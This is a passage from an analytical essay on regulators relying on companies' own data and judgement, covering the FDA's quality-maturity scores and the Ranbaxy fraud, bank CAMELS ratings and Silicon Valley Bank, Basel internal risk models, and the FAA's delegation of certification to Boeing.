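A factory can comply with every rule and still break down often. Hospitals and wholesalers tend to assume that any approved generic is as good as another, so they buy on price, and a manufacturer that spends money to prevent breakdowns earns nothing extra. The FDA considers this a root cause of drug shortages. Quality problems and manufacturing delays accounted for 42% of new shortages from 2022 to 2024, according to an FDA official's presentation, *An Update on CDER’s Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026). The FDA's voluntary Quality Management Maturity (QMM) programme scores how well a factory manages quality beyond the legal minimum.

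Teams of three assessors score five areas: management's commitment to quality, planning for disruptions, the quality system, technical excellence, and employee engagement. They score answers to standard questions from 1 to 5. For the use of risk management in decisions, for example, a factory gets 1 if it ignores risk, 3 if it considers risk systematically in commercial manufacturing, and 5 if it has "optimized" such decisions at every stage of a product's life. This is a firmer basis for comparison than Pre-Cert had, because every factory answers the same questions. The scores still depend partly on the assessors' judgment, and the FDA had to simplify some of the scales after assessors used them inconsistently.

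In the first trial, in 2024, the weakest of nine factories scored between 2.2 and 2.7 in the five areas, and one of the strongest scored between 4.4 and 4.9. The FDA concluded that its method could tell factories apart. But most factories' scores varied little from one area to another. This may be because sites that are managed well in one area tend to be managed well in the others, or because the assessors' general impression of a site influenced every score. Nine factories are also far too few to show whether high scorers have fewer shortages, which is what the rating is for.

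The FDA originally meant to publish the ratings. *FDA proposes to rate pharmaceutical manufacturing facilities* (Eglovitch, 2022) describes a white paper in which the agency argued that publication would let purchasers reward reliable manufacturers. When executives worried about their share price, the agency replied that news of recalls already did severe damage. An advisory committee backed a quality management maturity (QMM) programme by 9 votes to 0 in November 2022. In *Quality Management Maturity Program for Drug Manufacturing Establishments* (2023), the FDA then asked the public whether the results should be published.

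Manufacturers wanted regulatory rewards more than publicity. Jaworski and Eaton, in *Industry Remains Divided on Quality Management Maturity Proposal*, collected suggestions including lighter reporting of manufacturing changes, more waivers of inspections before approval, and better prices from government buyers. Pink Sheet's *What Carrots Will US FDA Offer For Quality Management Maturity Participation?* reported that fewer inspections were possible. Some people in the industry feared that less scrupulous companies would submit incomplete or fraudulent information to raise their ratings, a danger that grows with the value of the reward.

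*Industry groups express misgivings on FDA's QMM program* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports the objections to published ratings. Moderna and the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering warned that patients would mistake a low management score for a sign that the medicine itself was bad, and the society thought that some might stop taking their drugs. The Bulk Pharmaceuticals Task Force said that large companies could afford more elaborate systems, so scoring might push small ones out of the market. The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic manufacturers, blamed shortages on unsustainably low prices. It also questioned the FDA's reasoning, because the agency had justified QMM by pointing to shortages caused by quality problems while insisting that QMM measured neither product quality nor compliance.

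The fear of confusion is reasonable, since even specialists at FDA meetings had mixed up the two kinds of quality. But if nobody outside the factory sees the score, buyers can't pay more for reliability, which removes most of the original argument for the programme.

QMM was still a trial in 2026, when the FDA invited up to nine more factories to join a third round, with applications closing in April (FDA, 2026). Applicants needed an acceptable inspection status, and staff who enforce manufacturing rules would not be among the assessors. That separation should encourage candour, though it makes the score less useful for enforcement. Participants receive their scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and two follow-up meetings, but the invitation did not offer them lighter regulation.

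### The Application Integrity Policy and Ranbaxy

FDA reviewers work mostly from a drug company's own data and cannot repeat every test. In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that some generic drug makers had bribed FDA staff and others had submitted false data. The agency responded in 1991 with what is now called the Application Integrity Policy. It applies when the FDA finds a pattern of wrongful conduct, such as false statements or bribery, that raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. Reviewers then stop the scientific review of the affected applications until the agency establishes whether the data are valid. The FDA can make exceptions for drugs that patients badly need.

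The policy rests largely on distrust of the company, since the FDA may set aside an application in which it has found no fault. This is easy to justify, because once a company has invented some of its results, a reviewer can't tell which numbers in its next application are real.

The case of Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, shows how late such a finding can come. In 2004 the World Health Organization removed some of the company's HIV drugs from its approved list after finding problems in the studies meant to show that they matched the originals. Consultants whom Ranbaxy had hired to audit its factories also privately warned it of manufacturing violations. The FDA kept approving its products during this time. The decisive evidence came from Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy manager who had investigated the company's data at his superior's request. He resigned in 2005 and contacted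 the FDA that August.

FDA inspectors visited the company's Paonta Sahib factory in early 2006 and found incomplete test records and an inadequate programme for testing whether drugs stayed stable over time. The agency sent a warning letter that June. In September 2008 it blocked imports of more than 30 generic drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second factory, Dewas. It applied the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib only in February 2009, three and a half years after Thakur's tip. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges in 2013, and the company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. The subsidiary admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests. The company had run some of them on the same day or within a few days of one another instead of months apart.

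Ordinary inspections had difficulty catching this because inspectors examine records, and the company was falsifying them. A track record based on documents can expose carelessness fairly well, but the FDA needed someone from inside the company to uncover deliberate fraud.

To regain normal treatment under the policy, a company must cooperate with the investigation, identify everyone involved in the wrongdoing and remove them from authority over FDA matters. It must also commission a credible internal review, usually with outside experts, and carry out a plan to correct what went wrong. The FDA inspects again before it resumes normal review. A court-approved settlement in 2012 also required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to audit its applications, withdraw any that contained false statements, and set up an office in the United States to check the reliability of its data.

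The FDA had confined the 2009 sanction to applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib, so Ranbaxy could still win approval for other products. In November 2011 the agency approved its generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, made in New Jersey. Limiting the sanction spared factories with no proven fault and kept cheap drugs available, but it depended on the assumption that the dishonesty was confined to one site. In January 2014, eight months after the guilty plea, the FDA banned products from another Ranbaxy factory, Toansa, where inspectors had found that staff retested failed materials until they got acceptable results. Sun Pharma bought Ranbaxy in 2015 and announced two years later that the FDA had lifted its import ban on another of the company's factories, at Mohali.

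## Bank supervisory ratings and the permissions that depend on them

American bank regulators rely on judgements about companies more heavily than the FDA does. They give every bank a confidential rating, which affects what the bank may buy, how quickly its applications go through, what it pays for deposit insurance and how often examiners visit. They have used the system since 1979 on thousands of banks, many of which later failed, so researchers can check whether the ratings predict failure.

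### The CAMELS rating

Examiners visit a bank, read its records, review its loans and meet its managers. They then score six things, whose initials spell CAMELS:

- Capital adequacy: whether the bank has enough capital to absorb unexpected losses.
- Asset quality: how likely its loans and investments are to lose money.
- Management: how well the board and executives identify and control the bank's risks.
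- Earnings: whether profits are large and steady enough to support the bank.
- Liquidity: whether the bank can pay depositors and other creditors when they want their money.
- Sensitivity to market risk: how badly changes in interest rates or other prices could hurt it.

Each component gets a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the bank gets a composite rating on the same scale. A bank rated 1 or 2 is basically sound. A 3 brings closer supervision, a 4 means failure is a real possibility, and a 5 means it is highly probable. The composite is usually close to the component scores, but it isn't a simple average. Under the current rules, last revised in 1996, examiners must give management "special consideration".

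The management score comes closest to a judgement of trustworthiness. Examiners consider whether the board oversees the bank properly, whether internal audits work, whether the bank obeys the law and whether insiders are enriching themselves. Under the 1996 rules, they also consider the bank's record of responding to criticism from auditors and supervisors. Two banks with identical balance sheets can therefore get different composite ratings if one of them ignores its auditors.

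In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the agencies that supervise banks, proposed revising CAMELS. According to the proposal, regulators analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management had influenced the composite rating more than any other component, particularly in recent years.

### What a downgrade costs

Suppose a bank's composite and management scores both fall from 2 to 3. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, the bank is no longer "well managed", a status that requires a composite score of 1 or 2 and at least a satisfactory management score. The status matters most to a parent company that has used it to enter businesses such as insurance or securities underwriting. The parent must agree with the Federal Reserve (the Fed) on a plan to fix the problems, and it needs the Fed's permission to start more such activities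 or buy companies that engage in them. If the bank has not recovered after 180 days, the Fed can make the parent sell the bank or give up the additional businesses.

The bank also loses access to faster review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treats some applications from well-rated banks, such as those to open a new branch, as approved unless it objects within a set period. A bank rated 3 has to wait for a decision.

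A downgrade also has less visible consequences. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses the rating to set the bank's insurance premium, and the Fed uses it to decide whether to lend to the bank in an emergency (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013, *Inconsistent Regulators*). The rating also affects decisions on mergers and on access to government programmes. By default, examiners must visit a bank every 12 months, but they can wait 18 months if the bank is small enough and in good condition. A downgraded bank loses the longer interval. A change in September 2026 made as many as 188 more community banks eligible for it (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

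Regulators may also ask the directors to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal commitment to fix the problems examiners found. If that fails, they can order the bank to stop a practice, remove its managers or end its deposit insurance. The sequence closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

Downgrades appear to change what banks do. The FFIEC's proposal cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues, who found that lending grew substantially more slowly at downgraded banks even after they tried to control for other factors. Some of that slowdown is presumably what regulators want. But if the rating was wrong, the unwarranted distrust also harms the bank's borrowers.

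There is decent evidence that the ratings are informative. Correia and colleagues (2025), cited in the same proposal, show that supervisory ratings are more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. The FDA has no comparable evidence for its scores of drug factories' management. The bank finding, however, covers the ratings as a whole and does not establish how much the management score contributes.

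### The same bank under two examiners

A reliable rating shouldn't depend on who gives it. It is hard to test whether bank ratings do, because American banks can choose their regulators by choosing a charter. The OCC supervises banks with national charters, while a state agency and either the Fed or the FDIC supervise banks with state charters. If one agency's banks have better ratings, the agency may be rating them generously, or sounder banks may be choosing that agency.

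Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. A 1994 law, intended to reduce paperwork, led these examiners to take turns at many state-chartered banks instead of both examining them in the same year. The turns change every 12 or 18 months, whatever the bank's condition. Any one bank might deteriorate between two visits, but there is no reason for banks in general to be in worse shape when a federal examiner is due. The data ran from 1996 to 2010 and covered banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2 at their previous examination, because banks with worse ratings leave the rotation.

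The same bank could get a different rating depending on whether a federal or state examiner assigned it. Ratings seldom changed, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. Their share was 73% at banks that the Fed shared with the states and 60% at those the FDIC shared. They also made 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades, making 55% of the upgrades. On average, moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

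Local economic conditions explained much of the difference. State examiners were most lenient, compared with federal ones, when local unemployment was high, which suggests they worried that strict supervision would hurt local businesses and jobs. State agencies that were short of money and staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners went easy on banks that might later hire them.

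The evidence mostly suggests that state examiners were wrong to be more lenient, even though they may know local banks better. The more lenient the state examiner was towards a particular bank, the more likely that bank was to get into severe trouble later. States with more lenient examiners also had more and costlier bank failures, although a weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures.

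Agarwal and colleagues found that bank supervision became significantly more lenient when agencies switched from joint to alternating examinations. At medical device plants, by contrast, inspections by a new investigator predicted recalls better than repeat visits by a familiar one. Rotating people within one agency may keep them independent, but rotating between agencies with different incentives gives the lenient agency regular chances to undo the strict one's decisions.

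### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors, mostly in amounts above the federal insurance limit. It put much of the money into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a plan to restructure its finances. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on the morning of 10 March.

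The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its own 2023 review, sets out the management scores and what examiners knew when they gave them.

| Date of ratings letter | Management score | What examiners had found |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | Risk management well short of official guidance, with weaknesses in handling liquidity and interest rates |
| April 2020 | 2 | Risk managers without the authority, tools or resources to check the rest of the bank |
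| May 2021 | 2 | Basic gaps in controlling credit risk, and managers who reacted to problems instead of finding them |
| August 2022 | 3 | Inadequate board oversight, an ineffective risk programme and weak internal audit |

SVB outgrew the Fed's programme for regional banks in 2021, and a larger, more experienced team took over. By November that team had found six faults in how the bank managed liquidity. In its stress test, for example, SVB based its predictions of depositor behaviour on banks that were not comparable. The team considered a downgrade, but Fed staff in Washington let it skip the 2021 rating to gather more support for one. The team examined SVB's governance in early 2022, sent its findings in May, and lowered the composite and management scores to 3 on 17 August, nine months after first discussing a downgrade.

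The reviewers attributed the delay partly to examiners treating SVB's good financial results, and the absence of any losses from weak controls, as offsetting its weaknesses. The new team was also reluctant to reverse a rating that colleagues had issued only months before. Examiners gave the bank credit for making progress even though it was still far below the required standard. SVB had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022, but examiners did not cite it for a violation because it was looking for one.

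SVB's good ratings also made its problems harder to find. Its liquidity rating was 1 until August 2022. Partly for that reason, examiners under the regional programme looked at liquidity only lightly, and one person typically covered several subjects. The main danger in rewarding a good rating with less scrutiny is that the regulator is less likely to find evidence that the rating is wrong.

Even when they downgraded the bank in August 2022, examiners missed the danger that brought it down. They lowered the liquidity score only to 2 and described the bank's buffer as sufficient. By the end of that month, SVB's own stress test showed it roughly $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October, SVB's managers changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the modelled need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Examiners knew about the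 changes and planned to assess them in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of the review, reports that in January they also planned to lower the score for market risk. They were still preparing a memorandum of understanding when the bank failed.

The FDIC made a similar mistake with Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB. It rated the bank's management as satisfactory from 2017 until the day before the bank closed, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes*.

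### Secrecy and appeals

Examiners disclose ratings to a bank's directors and senior managers, but neither the examiners nor the bank may publish them. The main reason is that news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Secrecy may also make bankers more candid with examiners. But it complicated the Fed's handling of SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, who sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, his bank's supervisor. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that, after discussing SVB's downgrade, Fed officials considered removing him from the board but decided that his departure might reveal the downgrade.

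Some commenters on the FFIEC's proposal wanted regulators to publish composite ratings after 90 or 180 days (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026, *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated*). SVB's downgrade would then have become public in mid-November 2022 or mid-February 2023, both before the bank failed. Depositors might have forced the managers to act, or they might have run sooner. Secrecy also harms fairness, because a bank can't compare its rating with a rival's. Agarwal and colleagues could measure inconsistency only because they had access to confidential Fed data.

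A bank that disagrees with its rating can appeal within the agency that issued it. The 1994 law that led to alternating examinations also requires each federal banking agency to hear these appeals promptly. The official who decides the appeal must not report, directly or indirectly, to the person who made the original decision. Agencies must also protect banks from retaliation by examiners. Still, a bank may hesitate to accuse examiners who will be back within 18 months, and secrecy prevents it from seeking public support.

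### What regulators changed in 2026

The Fed has a separate rating system for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, which grades each company on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The possible grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". Before 2026, a company with a single deficient grade lost its "well managed" status. Since 16 January, a company can keep the status with one deficient-1 if its other two grades are acceptable, according to PolicyRisk. The Fed also stopped presuming that a single deficient-1 calls for formal enforcement, according to Cravath's *FFIEC Proposes Updates to Federal Banking Agencies*, but it kept that presumption for a deficient-2.

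About 80% of these large companies counted as well managed by June 2026, sharply more than in 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Fed had relaxed the definition, so the increase is not evidence that their management had improved. SVB's parent had a deficient-1 for governance in August 2022 and a conditional pass for liquidity. It would have qualified as well managed under the new test unless its capital grade was also deficient. The bank's own CAMELS rating of 3 would still have triggered restrictions.

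The FFIEC's May proposal would also change CAMELS itself, ending the "special consideration" for management. Examiners could generally give a management score of 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness resulted in "material financial risk", although serious lawbreaking or unreliable reporting could also justify such a score. They would also no longer routinely consider how well a bank had responded to earlier criticism. That seems a mistake, because whether a company makes the fixes it promised is among the more objective things an examiner can record about its managers.

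On 4 December 2026, the FFIEC (2026) announced a final revision of the CAMELS rating system that keeps its basic structure and focuses ratings on material risks. The FFIEC can only recommend that its member agencies adopt the revision. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old system until then (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026). In August, the OCC and FDIC had already told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they could look (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026).

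Federal banking agencies have also stopped examining banks for reputation risk, the risk that bad publicity will make a bank lose customers or money. Critics argued that examiners could use it to press banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers, such as gun sellers or cryptocurrency firms. Almost any customer might embarrass a bank, so examiners had a lot of room to act on their own political preferences. Defenders of these examinations can reply that a bank depends on depositors' confidence, and that SVB collapsed within two days of a badly received announcement. But examiners can still examine a bank's liquidity, including whether it could pay its depositors if they panicked. The change mainly stops them from acting on bad publicity before anyone can say how it would cause a loss. It is probably an improvement, because examiners could easily abuse that power.

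### The dispute over management scores

Banks complain that a low management score can lower the rating of a financially healthy institution because of faults in its paperwork. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* reports that, during the consultation on CAMELS, the industry asked for sharper limits on downgrades and suggested that regulators might abolish management scores. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, was concerned that examiners might count the same weakness twice, once under management and again under another component. The rotation study gives the banks' complaint some support, since federal and state examiners differed most on the management score.

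The regulators' finding that management has influenced composite ratings the most is weaker support than it may seem. If bad management is what usually distinguishes troubled banks from healthy ones, a good rating system would show the same pattern.

In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026), Rossi argues for keeping the scrutiny because regulators would otherwise miss clear signs of future problems. Poor controls may take years to produce a loss, and capital and earnings can look healthy until then. The FFIEC conceded in its proposal that banks might neglect controls that no longer affected their ratings, and that the ratings might become less informative, though it considered this unlikely.

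People on both sides cite SVB. According to testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to focus on core financial risks. This criticism has some merit, since SVB's examiners produced long lists of faulty processes while underestimating its exposure to withdrawals and rising interest rates. But the governance examination also led to the only composite downgrade SVB received before it failed. In August 2022 its examiners did not believe the bank's safety was under threat, so under the May proposal they would have had trouble justifying even a 3 unless they relied on a violation of law. A rule that requires material financial risk before a downgrade works only if examiners can recognise that risk, which SVB's examiners could not do.

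The new threshold may not make ratings more consistent either. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that the FFIEC had left "material financial risk" legally ambiguous. Examiners who disagree about whether a bank's managers are competent could just as easily disagree about whether the managers' incompetence is material.

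Scott's *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (2026) proposes that regulators keep the management score and work with banks and others to agree on what evidence should support it, how to analyse that evidence and which measures to use. This is more promising than abolishing the score, because it addresses the inconsistency directly. Examiners could, for instance, record how many serious findings a bank had left uncorrected past the deadline. Banks would try to improve such figures without fixing the underlying problems, as SVB's managers did with their stress test, so examiners would still have to check whether the problems had been fixed.

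## Letting trusted companies do part of the regulator's work: bank risk models and Boeing

Silicon Valley Bank's managers could lower their modelled need for cash because they ran the stress test themselves. Regulators sometimes delegate more than that, letting an approved company perform a check that they would otherwise do themselves or whose method they would otherwise prescribe. Large banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital the law requires. Boeing employees certify on the US government's behalf that Boeing's aircraft meet safety rules. Frontier AI developers play a similar role when a regulator relies on their tests of their own models for dangerous capabilities.

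The company usually knows its product better than the regulator does, which is a good reason to use its knowledge, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable assessment.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital requirement

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, so it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Shareholders often prefer the bank to have less capital because they can then earn similar profits on a smaller investment. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators and central banks, agrees minimum standards that its members write into national law. Under its first standard, from 1988, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, whether that company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. A bank could therefore switch to riskier borrowers and charge them more interest without holding extra capital.

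Basel II, the 2004 standard, gave banks two ways to calculate their capital requirement. Under the standardised approach, regulators set a risk weight for each type of loan. A loan to a company without a credit rating normally has a weight of 100%, so the full 8% applies. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank uses its own model to estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Regulators supply the formula that turns this estimate into a capital requirement. The result is roughly the loss on the loan in a year so bad that it should happen once in a thousand years, minus the expected loss in an average year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

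A bank needs its supervisor's approval to use the internal approach. It has to show that its rating system is sound and that its managers rely on its estimates when they make loans. Two banks can lend the same amount to the same company and need different amounts of capital, because the supervisor trusts only one of them to measure the risk.

Take a loan of €1 million to an unrated company, with two and a half years left to run, on which the bank would lose 45% after a default. The standardised approach requires €80,000 of capital. The Basel II formula for loans to large companies gives these figures:

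| Bank's estimate of the probability of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | €23,700 |
| 0.5% | €55,700 |
| 1% | €73,900 |
| 1.5% | €84,500 |

If the true probability of default is 1%, a bank that reports 0.5% can hold €18,200 less capital. Its supervisor can't catch this by watching the loan, because the company will probably repay either way. Even with a thousand such loans, the supervisor might not find out quickly. The bank's estimate implies about five defaults a year and the true probability implies about ten, but defaults cluster in recessions, so a single year's count is weak evidence of which figure is right.

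### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German data on individual loans to find out what banks did with this freedom (*The limits of model-based regulation*, 2022). Germany introduced the internal approach in 2007, but banks adopted it at different times and moved their loans to it one group at a time. So for several years, the same company could have some loans under the internal approach and others under the standardised one. By comparing loans to the same company, the researchers could largely rule out that banks with approved models had weaker customers.

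The banks underestimated default rates. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* puts the gap between predicted and actual rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the example above, a bank that reported 0.5% when the actual rate was between 1% and 1.5% would hold a quarter to a third less capital than it should. Loans that banks made under the internal approach also defaulted more often and lost more money, yet carried lower risk weights.

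Some of this could be honest error, since the financial crisis began soon after the reform and few forecasters saw it coming. But error doesn't easily explain why underreporting was worse at the banks that gained more from it, or why banks charged higher interest on loans made under the internal approach. The higher rates suggest that the people setting the price knew about risk missing from the capital calculation. A supervisor had approved the models in all of these cases.

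Behn, Haselmann and Vig also found that the reform reduced large banks' capital charges and that these banks then expanded their lending, taking business from smaller banks that had not adopted models. In a policy brief, also called *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, they objected that Basel III, the next standard, still relied on models and added complexity. They favoured simpler, more transparent rules.

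### The floor under model-based capital

The Basel Committee kept the models but limited how far banks could use them to lower their capital requirements. The output floor, agreed in 2017 as part of the final Basel III reforms, prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The committee also set a minimum default probability that banks can enter in their models, and stopped them from using the advanced version of the models for loans to large companies and other banks.

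If every loan in a bank were like the one above, the floor would be €58,000 per loan. A bank that reported a default probability of 0.1% would have to hold €58,000 instead of €23,700, so the floor works well against extreme understatement. It helps much less when a bank reports 0.5% and the true figure is 1%. That bank's requirement would rise from €55,700 to €58,000, still far below the correct €73,900, and the German study found errors of about this size. Also, once a bank reaches the floor, choosing safer borrowers no longer lowers its requirement, which is the problem that models were supposed to solve.

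The European Union began applying the floor in January 2025 at 50%, and it rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief after that. Britain's version is due to start in January 2027. The United States has had a stricter limit since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires large banks that use models to meet the standardised requirement in full as well.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

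The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new type of airliner. Every finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. Congress allows the FAA to delegate much of this work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for manufacturers, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA approves a company and the company appoints the people who act for the agency. Boeing appointed about 1,500 people, whom it paid and supervised, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. The agency wanted this arrangement partly because its specialists were getting too many enquiries.

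A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that appointees under the old one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check was gone.

The FAA meant to delegate the review of routine, low-risk designs and keep the review of anything new or critical to safety. For the 737 MAX, an updated version of Boeing's best-selling jet, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

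### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

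Boeing's designees knew several things about MCAS that might have worried the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff feared that presenting it as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, and a designee approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Several designees knew of this and did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In 2016 another designee asked whether repeated activation was dangerous. Boeing looked into it, decided it broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about the question.

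Some designees did raise safety concerns inside Boeing, but to take an issue further they had to go past the managers who controlled their careers. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the designees who replied perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The easiest reform is therefore probably to require designees to report safety concerns directly to the FAA, and to protect those who do. This would make it harder for them to justify staying silent, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

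FAA staff were poorly placed to notice what was missing. The office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The agency at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in March 2016, it didn't update the affected certification plans or notify this office. FAA test pilots knew about the change because it affected their flights, but they didn't tell colleagues elsewhere in the agency.

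The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the aircraft because they had been so little involved. The panel thought the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Delegation can weaken a regulator even when nobody lies, because engineers who stop doing the work become worse at checking it and may no longer recognise which tasks are too important to delegate. The German bank study doesn't test for this loss of expertise, though it warns about sophisticated rules when misconduct is hard to detect.

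Some FAA employees felt outmatched. One wrote in a staff survey that dealing with Boeing was like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In the agency's certification service, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the staff invited to the wider survey replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

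Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* supports the report's main criticisms of delegation. Like the House report, it found that Boeing's structure didn't make its designees independent enough and that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS.

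The investigators disagreed about whether officials had broken the rules. The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The international panel found that FAA staff sometimes ignored their own rules and used outdated procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing* (2019). If the inspector general is right, the problem is more serious, because stricter compliance with the rules would not have prevented it.

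### The defence of delegation

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers because a regulator could not easily employ enough specialists to check every part of a modern airliner, and because the engineers who designed a part usually understand it best. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, so ending delegation would mean either a far larger FAA or very few new aircraft.

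Defenders can also point out that American commercial flying became very safe while the FAA delegated extensively. Shortly before the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. But these figures leave out both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines flying an aircraft the FAA had approved. They also reflect better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, so they can't show how well the FAA checked designs.

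A narrower defence is that Boeing was unusual. The House committee examined no other manufacturer's programme. The international panel looked at some others, though not exhaustively, and saw little sign that the FAA commonly let companies accept their own certification plans. Boeing did so for about 40% of the 737 MAX plans at first and for more later. This suggests keeping delegation but reserving new and critical systems for the government. The FAA already had such a policy but failed to apply it to MCAS, partly because Boeing had played down how new the system was. The most important decision under such a policy is which parts of a product are risky, and a regulator that relies on the company to identify them has delegated that decision.

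### Withdrawing permission and giving it back

The FAA had reasons to doubt Boeing before the crashes. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open, many of them about the company's failure to fix known problems. To settle them, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and make improvements, with up to $24 million more due if it fell short. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the company had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties.

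The agency tightened its oversight after the fatal 737 MAX crashes. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for that plane, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. It let Boeing keep most of its other delegated work.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Mechanics at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for repairs and failed to secure it properly. By then the FAA had been issuing the certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft itself for more than four years, so taking back the final check had not been enough to catch the mistake. The agency responded by limiting Boeing to 38 of these jets a month. This was a useful intermediate sanction because it cost Boeing money without closing the factory, and the FAA could relax it gradually. The limit had reached 47 a month by summer 2026, according to Funk (2026),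 *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

Later audits also found weaknesses in the government's oversight. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective. Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production* reported that the FAA's audits were not thorough enough to find important faults on the production line.

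In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. The agency had already renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, starting that June. The FAA (2025) argued that sharing the final check would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, and the Alaska Airlines accident partly supports that argument.

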